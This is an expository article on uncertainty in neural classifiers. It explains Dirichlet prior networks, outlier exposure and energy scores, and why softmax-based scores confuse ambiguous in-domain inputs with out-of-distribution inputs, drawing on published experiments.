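# Distributional and data uncertainty in neural classifiers, and why ambiguous inputs are mistaken for outliers

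## Three kinds of uncertainty and how a classifier can express them

A neural classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. The probabilities give a prediction and some indication of how far to trust it. Engineers use that indication to catch mistakes and to find inputs unrelated to the classifier's task (out-of-distribution, or OOD, detection). But a classifier can be uncertain for different reasons, and the class probabilities often look the same whichever reason applies.

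Given a scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9, a network that reads handwritten digits might assign each digit a probability of 0.5. It might assign the same probabilities to a photograph of a shoe, but the two inputs should be handled differently. The scrawl should go to a person, who may be able to identify the digit from context. A larger training set would help little if the ink really is compatible with both digits. The system should reject the shoe or, if shoes will keep arriving, someone should collect labelled pictures of them and retrain the network.

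Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, gave this practical difference as a reason for modelling the two cases separately. They used the example of active learning, in which a system chooses which new inputs people should label. An unfamiliar input is a sign that labelling similar data would help, whereas labelling more illegible scrawls would not.

A classifier need not give 50/50 probabilities for an outlier such as a shoe. Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a network trained on cats and dogs will very likely not split its probability evenly when shown a bird. The bird's features may fit "cat" badly and "dog" even worse, so most of the probability goes to "cat". Overconfidence on outliers is therefore a separate problem from confusing outliers with ambiguous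 inputs, and fixing either problem leaves the other unsolved.

### Data, model and distributional uncertainty

Malinin and Gales distinguish three sources of uncertainty in a prediction. Data uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, is inherent in the task and comes from overlapping classes, label errors and noisy images. More training data does not remove it. Model uncertainty is uncertainty about the network's parameters, which a finite training set never fully determines, and it shrinks as the training set grows. Distributional uncertainty arises when the input does not come from the distribution that produced the training data. In these terms, the scrawl is an ambiguous in-domain input and the shoe is an outlier.

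*Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning with application to Spoken Language Assessment* (Malinin, 2019) defines two of these ideas mathematically. The data uncertainty at an input x is the entropy of the true label distribution P(y | x), which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the labels. An input is out-of-distribution if its density p(x) under the training distribution falls below some threshold. The first definition concerns the labels given the input, and the second concerns only the input. A good estimate of P(y | x) therefore need not reveal anything about p(x), which causes most of the difficulty in this subject.

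Data uncertainty also depends on how people define the task. Malinin built a toy problem from three round clusters of points, one per class. The average entropy was 0.002 when the clusters were tight and 0.706 when they were spread four times as wide, against a maximum of ln 3, or about 1.10. Finer labels also raise data uncertainty, because a network that must distinguish makes of car will meet more ambiguous pictures than one that only has to distinguish cars from animals.

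Malinin and Gales combine the three sources in one formula for the probability of a label y, given an input x and training data D:

P(y | x, D) = ∫∫ P(y | μ) p(μ | x, θ) p(θ | D) dμ dθ

The rightmost term, p(θ | D), is a distribution over parameter settings θ, and its width is the model uncertainty. Given one setting θ and the input x, p(μ | x, θ) is a distribution over vectors μ of class probabilities, and its width is the distributional uncertainty. Given one such vector, P(y | μ) is the probability of each label, and the data uncertainty is how evenly the probability is spread across the labels. Each distribution depends on the one before it, so uncertainty about the parameters also widens the distribution over μ.

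Integrating over μ gives the ordinary Bayesian formula, P(y | x, D) = ∫ P(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ, which has only two levels. This discards the width of the distribution over μ. If the resulting class probabilities are uniform, the plausible values of μ may all have been uniform, or they may have favored different classes and averaged out.

In practice, Malinin and Gales replace p(θ | D) with a single trained network. This makes the calculation easy, but Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021) note in *Prior and Posterior Networks* that it also removes model uncertainty. Networks built on the framework therefore usually express only two of its three levels of uncertainty.

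### The dispute over terms

The Bayesian tradition has two categories, data and model uncertainty, and treats unfamiliar inputs as a source of model uncertainty. If p(θ | D) covers all the networks that fit the training data, those networks must agree near the data but can differ far from it. Their disagreement should therefore reveal an outlier without a third term. Gawlikowski and colleagues describe both this convention and the one that adds a distributional term. They count the bird shown to a cats-and-dogs network as a cause of model uncertainty, and report that the distributional term appears mostly in work on OOD detection.

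Malinin and Gales object mainly on practical grounds, since it is hard to choose a prior and an approximation that produce the required disagreement in a network with tens of millions of parameters. There is also a conceptual reason to agree with them. Model uncertainty is supposed to shrink as the training set grows, but a million more handwritten digits would not teach a network what to do with a shoe. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves a related result by constructing a case in which uncertainty stays at ln 2 however much data arrives from the distribution the model will face in use, while a single observation obtained by a different route removes it. "Epistemic", the usual Bayesian word for model uncertainty, therefore cannot mean both the uncertainty that the standard formula measures and the uncertainty that more training data would remove.

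Researchers still use these terms inconsistently. Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, renamed distributional uncertainty "knowledge uncertainty" and gave "epistemic" as a synonym, though Malinin's thesis notes in a footnote that "epistemic" normally also covers in-domain inputs from regions with sparse training data. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, keep the two-way split, while *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) writes "distributional (epistemic)" as if the words were interchangeable. *Position* (2025), a critique of the whole vocabulary, identifies three competing meanings of "epistemic": disagreement between models, the number of models still plausible, and how well the training data support a prediction. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*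 (2024) proposes replacing both terms.

Data uncertainty is irreducible only relative to the chosen inputs and model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that anyone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance. Likewise, a sharper scan of the scrawl might show where the pen lifted.

The three-way division seems more useful for detecting outliers because it has a separate term for what the detector is meant to find, but it does not draw a sharp boundary between in-domain inputs and outliers. For example, a seven in a handwriting style that appears only twice in the training set is in-domain by definition, but a method that responds to unfamiliarity will probably treat it much like an image of a shoe.

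### From a point on the simplex to a distribution over it

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, written zₖ for class k, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

μₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A softmax output is a point in the probability simplex, the set of all vectors of K non-negative numbers that sum to one. With three classes, the simplex is a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one class, the middle of an edge an even split between two, and the centre an even split among all three. An ordinary classifier assigns each input a single point, and the scrawl and the shoe get the same one, so the output cannot be used to tell them apart.

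A model can say more if it outputs a distribution over the simplex. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive concentration parameter αₖ per class and the density

Dir(μ; α) = [Γ(α₀) / Πₖ Γ(αₖ)] × Πₖ μₖ^(αₖ − 1), with α₀ = Σₖ αₖ

Here Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial, and the fraction in front makes the density integrate to one. The mean probability of class k is αₖ/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the α values. This sum is called the precision. At a fixed mean, a larger precision gives a sharper peak.

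We can think of the parameters as counts. Ulmer and colleagues recall the standard result that observing Nₖ labels of each class k updates a Dirichlet prior by adding Nₖ to each αₖ. Starting from the flat prior (1, 1, 1), nine observations of every class lead to (10, 10, 10). Both distributions have the even split as their mean, but the second reflects 27 observations and the first reflects none.

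Malinin and Gales specify what a good model should output in each situation. For a clear input, it should put a sharp peak in one corner of the simplex. For an input that could belong to any class, it should put an equally sharp peak in the centre, which represents high confidence that the classes are equally likely. For the scrawl, the peak would sit halfway along the edge between 4 and 9. For an outlier, it should spread the density evenly over the whole simplex, because no set of odds is better supported than another. They call a network that outputs such a distribution a prior network, and its behaviour depends heavily on the loss used to train it.

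Ulmer and colleagues trained three models on the Iris dataset, which records petal measurements for three species of flower. The models were a Dirichlet network, an ensemble of 50 ordinary networks, and a network with Monte Carlo dropout, which makes repeated predictions while randomly switching off units. For a flower in the overlap between two species, the Dirichlet network put its density between the corners for those two species, and most of the other models' predictions fell there too. For a point far from all three clusters, the Dirichlet network's density was almost uniform, while the ensemble and dropout predictions were still skewed towards two of the species. These are a few hand-picked points, so they don't establish that Dirichlet networks behave this well in general.

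An ordinary classifier's logits zₖ define a Dirichlet distribution if we set αₖ = exp(zₖ). Malinin and Gales show that the mean of this Dirichlet is exactly the softmax output. Adding a constant c to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged but multiplies the precision by exp(c). For example, logits of (0, 0, 0) give the flat Dirichlet (1, 1, 1), and adding ln 10, about 2.3, to each gives (10, 10, 10). The standard training loss depends only on the mean, so it doesn't train the precision to be meaningful.

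The word "representation" can mislead in work on prior networks. *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples* (Nandy, Hsu and Lee, 2020) uses it to mean the Dirichlet that the network outputs for an input. Elsewhere in deep learning, it usually refers to activations in the hidden layers, which are safer to call "features".

### Measures of total uncertainty

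A detector needs a single number per input. The simplest candidates use only the final class probabilities, written P(y = k | x), or Pₖ for short. Maximum probability is the largest of them:

max probability = maxₖ Pₖ

A low value means an unsure prediction. Entropy takes all the classes into account:

H[P] = −Σₖ Pₖ ln Pₖ

The entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally probable. Both quantities measure total uncertainty in the final probabilities, whatever its source. For a Dirichlet network, they depend only on the mean of the Dirichlet distribution.

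### Measures of spread

The remaining measures ask how widely the plausible vectors μ scatter. Two of them rest on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares one probability distribution with another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q is the average log-probability lost by forecasting with q instead of p when outcomes follow p. It is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q can change its value. For example, the divergence is 0.51 when p is (0.5, 0.5) and q is (0.9, 0.1), but 0.37 when they are swapped.

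Mutual information is total uncertainty minus expected data uncertainty:

I[y, μ] = H[E[μ]] − E[H[μ]]

E is the average over the distribution of μ. The first term is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, and the second is the average of the individual entropies. Suppose two models give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has entropy 0.69, but each prediction has entropy 0.33, so the mutual information is 0.37. If both models had given (0.5, 0.5), the total would still be 0.69, but the mutual information would be zero.

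*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes that, for ensembles, mutual information equals the average KL divergence from each member's prediction to the mean prediction. This is why the figure of 0.37 also appeared earlier as a KL divergence. Malinin and Gales read mutual information as model uncertainty when the scatter comes from the parameters θ, and as distributional uncertainty when it comes from a Dirichlet output. The calculation is the same in both cases, which is one reason the dispute over names persists.

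Expected pairwise KL divergence leaves out the mean and compares predictions with each other. For an ensemble of M models, *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) gives it as

EPKL = [1 / (M(M − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ KL(μ⁽ⁱ⁾ ‖ μ⁽ʲ⁾)

where μ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the prediction of model i. The two models above score 1.76. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) records that the expected pairwise divergence is an upper bound on mutual information. The gap, when the pairs are independent draws from one distribution, is the average divergence from the mean back to the individual predictions, and a divergence is never negative.

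For a Dirichlet the expected pairwise divergence has a strikingly simple form:

EPKL = (K − 1) / α₀

This follows from two averages that appear in the derivations of Malinin and Gales. The average of μₖ ln μₖ is (αₖ/α₀)(ψ(αₖ + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1)), and the average of ln μₖ is ψ(αₖ) − ψ(α₀), where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of ln Γ. Substituting both into the definition of the divergence and using ψ(a + 1) = ψ(a) + 1/a gives K/α₀ − 1/α₀. This doesn't depend on the position of the mean, and for a fixed number of classes K it is inversely proportional to the precision α₀.

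Differential entropy applies the idea of entropy to the density over the simplex:

h = −∫ p(μ | x) ln p(μ | x) dμ

Differential entropy is highest when the Dirichlet is flat. Unlike ordinary entropy, it can be negative and has no natural zero. Malinin's thesis therefore treats it as a relative measure, useful for ranking inputs by uncertainty but not for quantifying how uncertain each one is in absolute terms.

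### Three Dirichlets with the same mean

These measures behave differently on the Dirichlets (10, 10, 10), (1, 1, 1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which all have the mean (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). When all three parameters equal a, Malinin and Gales's closed form for mutual information reduces to ln 3 + ψ(a + 1) − ψ(3a + 1). With a = 1, the digamma terms come to −5/6, so the mutual information is 1.099 − 0.833, or about 0.27.

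| Dirichlet | Where the density lies | Max probability | Entropy | Mutual information | Expected pairwise KL | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 10) | peak in the centre | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 | −2.27 |
| (1, 1, 1) | flat | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.27 | 0.67 | −0.69 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | piled up at the corners | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.84 | 6.67 | −13.02 |

Maximum probability and entropy are the same in every row, as any other function of the mean would be. Mutual information differs between rows because it also depends on the individual draws. A vector drawn from (10, 10, 10) is close to an even split, while one drawn from (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) usually puts nearly all its probability on one class, and that class varies from draw to draw.

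In the last row, differential entropy differs from the other two measures of spread. It is highest for the flat distribution and falls on either side, so a detector that flags high differential entropy would rate (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) as the most familiar of the three inputs, while one that flags high mutual information would rate it as the least familiar. Either score can be appropriate, depending on what the classifier is trained to output for outliers. Malinin and Gales train for flat outputs, whereas Nandy and colleagues prefer density at the corners.

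Mutual information and differential entropy also don't depend on precision alone. Nandy and colleagues compare two Dirichlet distributions with a precision of 102, a confident prediction with parameters (0.01, 0.01, 101.98) and an ambiguous one with parameters (34, 34, 34). Mutual information is twelve times as high for the ambiguous prediction (0.0097 against 0.0008), and differential entropy is also higher (−3.45 against −199.1). So both measures are partly affected by data uncertainty, even though they were designed to ignore it. The expected pairwise divergence is 0.02 for both predictions.

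### Scoring a detector

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots detections against false alarms as the alarm threshold moves. This area is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen outlier above a randomly chosen in-domain input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so differential entropy works as a score even though it lacks an absolute scale.

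An experiment by Malinin and Gales shows how much the choice of measure can matter. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, as the in-domain data and Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, as the outliers. On clean images, an ordinary network's entropy reached an AUROC of 98.8%, and their prior network's differential entropy reached 100%. They then added heavy noise to the inputs, in both training and evaluation, to make the digit classes less distinct. The AUROC fell to 58.4% for the ordinary network's entropy but was still 99.8% for the prior network's differential entropy.

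Mutual information from the same prior network scored 22.3%, far below chance, so it usually ranked the noisy digits as stranger than the foreign characters. Hofman and colleagues, by contrast, found mutual information the best measure for OOD detection, but they compared it with measures built on other loss functions, not with differential entropy. Both findings can be true because mutual information measures the scatter in whatever distribution a model outputs, and Malinin and Gales later found on synthetic data that their original training loss had produced more scatter at the boundaries between classes than outside the training data.

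## Why softmax scores cannot tell an ambiguous input from an outlier

The usual way to find outliers with an ordinary classifier is to flag inputs whose maximum probability is low or whose entropy is high. Both scores depend only on the final class probabilities, which are the mean of whatever distribution p(μ | x) the model places over the simplex:

P(y = k | x) = ∫ μₖ p(μ | x) dμ = E[μₖ]

As Malinin and Gales point out, either data uncertainty or distributional uncertainty can produce a flat mean, and no function of the class probabilities can distinguish the two. Rescaling the logits doesn't help, because two inputs with the same class probabilities have logits that differ only by a constant added to every logit. Dividing all the logits by the same number, a common correction for overconfidence, still gives both inputs the same probabilities.

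The argument applies when ambiguous inputs and outliers get the same probabilities, but it doesn't prove that they will. A digit classifier could in principle split its probability evenly between two classes for every ambiguous scrawl and evenly among all ten for every outlier. The entropies would then be 0.69 and 2.30, and a threshold between them would separate the two groups perfectly. Ordinary training gives no reason to expect this, because it includes no outliers and so doesn't directly control the outputs for them, whereas outlier exposure trains the classifier to give outliers particular outputs.

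### The optimum of outlier exposure

Outlier exposure adds a second term to the usual training loss. The first term rewards probability on the correct label of each in-domain example, and the second rewards uniform probabilities on a collection of example outliers:

L = E_in[−ln f(y | x)] + λ E_out[−(1/K) Σₖ ln f(k | x)]

Here f(k | x) is the network's probability for class k, and λ is the weight on the outliers. To find the best possible f, take a single input x, and let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be its densities under the in-domain distribution and the distribution of training outliers. Its contribution to the loss is

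−Σₖ [p_in(x) p(k | x) + λ p_out(x)/K] ln f(k | x)

where p(k | x) is the true label distribution for in-domain inputs. A sum of this form is smallest when f is proportional to the terms in brackets. Dividing them by their total, p_in(x) + λ p_out(x), gives

f(k | x) = r p(k | x) + (1 − r)/K, with r = p_in(x) / [p_in(x) + λ p_out(x)]

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) proved this result. The number r is the weighted share of in-domain density at x, which is 1 where only in-domain inputs occur and 0 where only training outliers do. The ideal output therefore mixes the true label distribution with the uniform one, using r as the mixing weight, and r is the quantity an outlier detector needs.

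With ten classes, different combinations of r and p(k | x) give the same output:

| Input | r | True label distribution | Top probability | Each other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, surely in-domain | 1 | one certain label | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Clear, as likely an outlier as not | 0.5 | one certain label | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Ambiguous, surely in-domain | 1 | one label at 55%, nine at 5% | 0.55 | 0.05 |
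| Fully ambiguous, surely in-domain | 1 | ten labels at 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Surely an outlier | 0 | irrelevant | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The second and third rows have identical outputs, and so do the last two. In each pair, one input should go to a human expert and the other may be unrelated to the task. These outputs minimize the loss, so a larger network or more data would only bring the classifier closer to them.

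The maximum probability at the optimum can be written as

maxₖ f(k | x) − 1/K = r × [maxₖ p(k | x) − 1/K]

Either factor on the right can make the score low. For a fully ambiguous input, the bracket is zero, so the score is 1/K whatever r is. Bitterwolf and colleagues themselves describe a case where this score is too weak to separate in-domain inputs from outliers.

The full softmax vector can still contain information that its largest entry lacks. Suppose a scrawl could be a 4 or a 9 but certainly isn't any other digit. Its ideal output is 0.5 for those two classes and zero for the rest. No outlier can get that output, because the second term of the mixture gives every class a probability of at least (1 − r)/K. When at least one label is impossible, the smallest class probability equals this bound, so r could be calculated from it. Maximum probability ranks the scrawl (0.50) as slightly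 stranger than the half-outlier in the table (0.55), while entropy ranks the half-outlier as stranger (1.68 against 0.69). An ambiguous input is therefore completely indistinguishable from an outlier only when every class is possible. However, using the smallest probability as a detector would require accurate estimates of numbers close to zero.

Outlier exposure works well on standard tests. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as "truck" and "frog", and set each detector's threshold so that 95% of in-domain images passed. The ordinary classifier let through an average of 53% of outliers across seven test sets, compared with 15% for the one trained with outlier exposure. But CIFAR-10 contains few ambiguous images, so these results are weak evidence of how outlier exposure handles the cases in the lower rows of the table.

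### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed to bypass the class probabilities and use the logits zₖ directly. Their energy score is

E(x) = −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

and a high energy marks an outlier. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number have maximum probabilities of 1.00 and 0.99, which are almost impossible to separate, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. They explain the difference through the identity ln(max probability) = E(x) + z_max, where z_max is the largest logit. In-domain inputs tend to have a low energy and a high z_max, so the two partly cancel in the maximum probability.

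The energy score looks promising in terms of Dirichlet distributions too. With exponentiated logits as the concentration parameters,

−E(x) = ln α₀

So the negative energy is the logarithm of the precision. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, does not constrain the precision, because adding a constant c to every logit lowers the energy by c without changing the predicted probabilities. The constant can differ between inputs, so two networks could predict the same probabilities for every input, and have the same training loss, but rank the inputs in opposite orders by energy.

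Liu and colleagues argue that training nevertheless pushes down the energy of in-domain examples, because it raises the logit of the correct label. But it also lowers the other logits. A small gradient step of size η on the logits for an example with label y changes the negative energy by

η (P_y − Σₖ Pₖ²)

to first order. If the network gives 90% to the correct one of two classes, the bracket is 0.9 − 0.82 = 0.08, so the energy falls. If it gives 50% to each, the bracket is zero. The push that Liu and colleagues describe is real for images that the network classifies confidently and correctly, and it disappears for evenly ambiguous ones.

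We can also split the energy into two parts. Since ln Pₖ = zₖ + E(x) for every class, averaging over the classes gives

−E(x) = z̄ − (1/K) Σₖ ln Pₖ

where z̄ is the mean logit. The second part depends only on the class probabilities, so it is one more measure of total uncertainty. The first part is the free constant. In a network with a linear last layer, the cross-entropy gradients for the K classes' weights add up to zero, so plain gradient descent doesn't change the sum of those weights, and weight decay (a routine penalty on large weights) shrinks it. The mean logit should then stay small, which leaves the energy largely dependent on the class probabilities after all.

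When the mean logit is zero, the negative energy is lowest, at ln K, for uniform class probabilities, so a fully ambiguous input gets the most outlier-like score possible. An even split between two classes scores much closer to a clear image. With ten classes and a probability of 0.0001 for each class that the network rules out, the negative energy is 8.3 for a clear image, 7.5 for a two-way tie and 2.3 for a ten-way tie. By this calculation, the energy score should be better than maximum probability at distinguishing a digit that could be a 4 or a 9 from an outlier, but no better for an input that could belong to any class.

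Published comparisons suggest that the energy adds a little information on ordinary benchmarks. Liu and colleagues replaced maximum probability with energy for a CIFAR-10 classifier and tested it on six sets of outliers. The average share of missed outliers at the 95% threshold fell from 51% to 33%, but the average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the six sets. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) averaged 25 training runs and found almost no difference between energy and softmax entropy. The AUROC was 94.6% for energy and 94.4% for entropy with house numbers as outliers, and 88.9% and 89.4% with CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs from a hundred other classes.

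Adding outliers to the training data changes the picture. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned networks with a penalty that pushes in-domain energies below one margin, m_in, and outlier energies above a higher one, m_out. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that the ideal network then has the true class probabilities p(k | x) and an energy of

E(x) = r m_in + (1 − r) m_out

Here the free constant in the logits encodes r, separately from the class probabilities. A fully ambiguous in-domain input would have flat probabilities and low energy, while an outlier would have high energy. In theory, this method therefore avoids the confusion that outlier exposure introduces.

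The measured advantage is inconsistent. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned network missed 3.3% of outliers, compared with 8.5% for outlier exposure. Bitterwolf and colleagues, who used different training outliers and test sets, found that energy training missed 18.6% and outlier exposure 15.2%. Neither group tested ambiguous inputs separately, although the two optima differ most on those inputs.

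### Three overlapping classes

Malinin and Gales tested this confusion on synthetic data, where they could choose how much the classes overlapped. They drew points from three round Gaussian clusters whose centres were the same distance apart, and trained a prior network with one hidden layer of 50 units. The training data also included points outside the clusters, with a flat Dirichlet as their target.

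With a standard deviation of σ = 1, the clusters were separate. The network's entropy was low where there was data and high elsewhere, so entropy worked as an outlier detector. The true label distribution had high entropy on the boundaries between classes, but hardly any data fell there.

With σ = 4, the clusters overlapped, and entropy was high both in the overlap in the middle of the data and in the region far outside it. No entropy threshold could separate the two regions. The overlap alone gives the true labels an average entropy of almost two thirds of the maximum.

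The differential entropy of the same network stayed low throughout the training region and rose outside it. This comparison is the most useful part of the experiment because it holds the network fixed. The Dirichlet output contained the information needed to separate the class overlap from inputs outside the training region, and taking the mean removed that information. The test is small, though, and Malinin and Gales show the result as maps of the two scores, without an AUROC.

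### ImageNet photographs with several valid labels

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) looked for the same confusion in large image classifiers. They argue that scores based on logits measure whether a network is unsure which of its labels to assign, whereas detecting outliers requires determining whether the input comes from another distribution. These scores can therefore mistake an in-domain input with an uncertain label for an outlier, and miss an outlier with a confident label.

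For the first case, Li and colleagues used ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each photograph has one official label, but many show several objects, so a picture of a desk could reasonably be labelled "keyboard", "mouse" or "monitor". They used human annotations of all the valid labels to find photographs with more than one, then tried to separate these from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the 1,000. They tested networks ranging from ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, to a very large model pre-trained on internet-scale data.

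The photographs with several labels had clearly higher uncertainty than other in-domain photographs. The AUROC for separating them from ImageNet-OOD was about 60%, lower than for ImageNet as a whole. The pattern was similar for maximum probability, maximum logit, entropy and energy.

The experiment has two limitations. First, a photograph of a keyboard and a mouse isn't ambiguous like an illegible scrawl, because both labels are true. The network is uncertain because softmax probabilities must sum to one, so it can't give both labels a high probability. A network with a separate yes-or-no output for each class could be confident about both. Either kind of image has the same effect on a softmax detector. Second, ImageNet-OOD is difficult even without ambiguous photographs, so the gap between 60% and 100% overstates the effect of ambiguity. The drop from the ordinary test to the one with several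 labels is a better measure.

### Outliers with confident labels

Classifiers can also make the reverse error and treat outliers as ordinary inputs. Li and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on the "Striped" class of Textures, a collection of close-up photographs of patterns and surfaces. All the logit-based scores performed about as well as chance at detecting the striped images as outliers. The distribution of uncertainty looked the same on these images as on in-domain photographs, and a ResNet-50 was highly confident about many of them.

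Li and colleagues trained a simple network to tell cars from trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. It classified the dogs as trucks, and its confidence scores for them entirely overlapped its scores for real trucks. As with the bird shown to a cats-and-dogs network, the features that separate the known classes may not be enough to identify an input that belongs to neither.

Across 14 networks and three sets of outliers, maximum probability missed an average of 66.5% of outliers at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-domain images. The averages for maximum logit, entropy and energy were also above 60%. Larger models missed fewer outliers, but on ImageNet-OOD, maximum probability still missed 56% with the largest model, compared with 83% with a ResNet-18.

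Li and colleagues present these misses as outliers with low uncertainty, but ambiguous in-domain images probably also contribute to the 66.5% figure. The threshold is set to accept 95% of in-domain images, so it rejects only the most uncertain 5%. If many in-domain images are ambiguous, that threshold is lenient, and an outlier that the classifier labels with only moderate confidence will pass.

Language models have the same difficulty. Li and colleagues trained BART to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it on sentence pairs from two other datasets. At the 95% threshold, the four scores missed 95–96% of the pairs in SNLI, which come from image captions, and 83–88% of those in QNLI, which come from questions about Wikipedia articles. The SNLI result is less alarming than it looks because SNLI poses the same task with the same labels, so a confident answer may well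 be correct, and a user might not want the system to reject it.

Confidence on an outlier also varies from one trained network to another. Mukhoti and colleagues prove this with the formula for mutual information, which is an ensemble's total uncertainty minus the average entropy of its members' predictions. Suppose an ensemble has the same total uncertainty on an outlier and an ambiguous input, but more mutual information on the outlier. Then the average entropy must be lower on the outlier, so at least one member's prediction must be less uncertain on the outlier than on the ambiguous input.

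Two networks might predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) for an outlier, and both predict (0.5, 0.5) for an ambiguous input. Each network's prediction has an entropy of 0.33 on the outlier and 0.69 on the ambiguous input, so any entropy threshold low enough to catch the outlier also catches the ambiguous input. In a one-dimensional experiment with five networks, Mukhoti and colleagues found that entropy was reliably high only for ambiguous points. For outliers in the gap between the training clusters, some networks had high entropy and others had low entropy.

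### Why common benchmarks hide the confusion

Many papers report good results with softmax scores despite this built-in problem. Mukhoti and colleagues explain that this is mainly because nearly every image in a curated dataset has one obvious label. Data uncertainty is then close to zero for in-domain inputs, so entropy nearly equals mutual information. Entropy therefore separates in-domain inputs from outliers about as well as a score designed for the purpose, and may even do better. It stops doing so once ambiguous images are included, and Mukhoti and colleagues built a version of MNIST with added ambiguous digits to show the failure.

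Malinin and Gales trained a prior network on CIFAR-10 and tested how well its uncertainty measures separated CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers. Entropy reached an AUROC of 98.2%, and differential entropy reached 98.5%. They acknowledged that such results suggest little benefit from newer measures like differential entropy, and attributed this to the distinct classes in CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The large gap between entropy and differential entropy appeared only after they added heavy noise to the MNIST digits.

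Averaging can hide the problem even when a benchmark contains some ambiguous inputs. AUROC is an average over in-domain inputs, so each group counts in proportion to its size. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 99% for clear images and only 50% for ambiguous ones. If 2% of the in-domain images are ambiguous, the overall AUROC is 98%, and readers would probably not notice the problem. If 30% are ambiguous, as they might be in medical scans or handwriting, the overall AUROC is 84%.

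The way people assemble benchmarks can make ambiguous images even rarer. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) describes a re-examination of doubtful photographs in ImageNet's validation set to find outliers. Of 474 photographs first marked as belonging to no ImageNet class, only 205 were certain outliers, while 197 showed a valid ImageNet object and 72 remained ambiguous. Of another 2,123 marked "uncertain", 450 were certain outliers, 765 had a valid class and 908 remained ambiguous.

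Of these 2,597 photographs, 980 stayed unresolved after careful inspection. Benchmark builders have good reason to leave such images out, because a benchmark needs a firm answer for every image, but a deployed classifier will still encounter them. Even a human annotator's doubt about an image's label is weak evidence that the image is an outlier, since barely a fifth of the "uncertain" photographs were certain outliers.

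### Recent tests on ambiguous in-domain data

Several papers from 2026 examine the difficult in-domain inputs separately. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied classifiers trained on unreliable labels. It split the in-domain test images into those each network classified correctly and those it misclassified, then measured how well standard scores separated the misclassified images from outliers.

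There is a simple reason to expect trouble here. Suppose that, with probability ρ, someone replaces a training label with one drawn at random from all K classes. The labels at x then follow the distribution

(1 − ρ) p(k | x) + ρ/K

which has the same form as the optimum of outlier exposure, with 1 − ρ in place of r. A network that fitted these labels faithfully with ρ = 0.5 would treat every clear in-domain image like the half-outlier in the earlier table.

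The seven training methods that Mao and colleagues tested are meant to counteract bad labels. They largely restore accuracy but are much less consistent at keeping outliers separate. On CIFAR-100 with a noise rate of 50%, six of the methods reached accuracies between 74.6% and 79.3%, but their AUROC against unrelated images ranged from 56.6% to 76.1%. The most accurate method had an AUROC of only 63.9%. These results come from single training runs, so the exact order of the methods may not be reliable.

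Most of the overlap came from images that the network got wrong with low confidence, which made up 93% of the errors. For DivideMix, one of the methods, training on noisy rather than clean labels reduced the AUROC between misclassified images and outliers from about 71% to about 50%, even though the network made fewer errors. Mao and colleagues call this "uncertainty collapse". The methods ranked almost the same under maximum probability, maximum logit, entropy and energy, which supports the view that the choice among these scores matters little.

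However, a misclassified image isn't necessarily ambiguous, and a person might find many of these images easy to classify. The images were the same whether the labels were clean or noisy, so the comparison suggests that training caused much of the overlap. Even with clean labels, an AUROC of 71% leaves considerable overlap.

Human votes measure ambiguity more directly. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) uses CIFAR-10H, which records how several people labelled each image in the CIFAR-10 test set, and observes that annotators can disagree about an in-domain image while an outlier looks unambiguous to all of them. It concludes that OOD detection is the wrong test for uncertainty that comes from annotators' disagreement. Li and colleagues argue the converse, that label uncertainty is the wrong tool for OOD detection.

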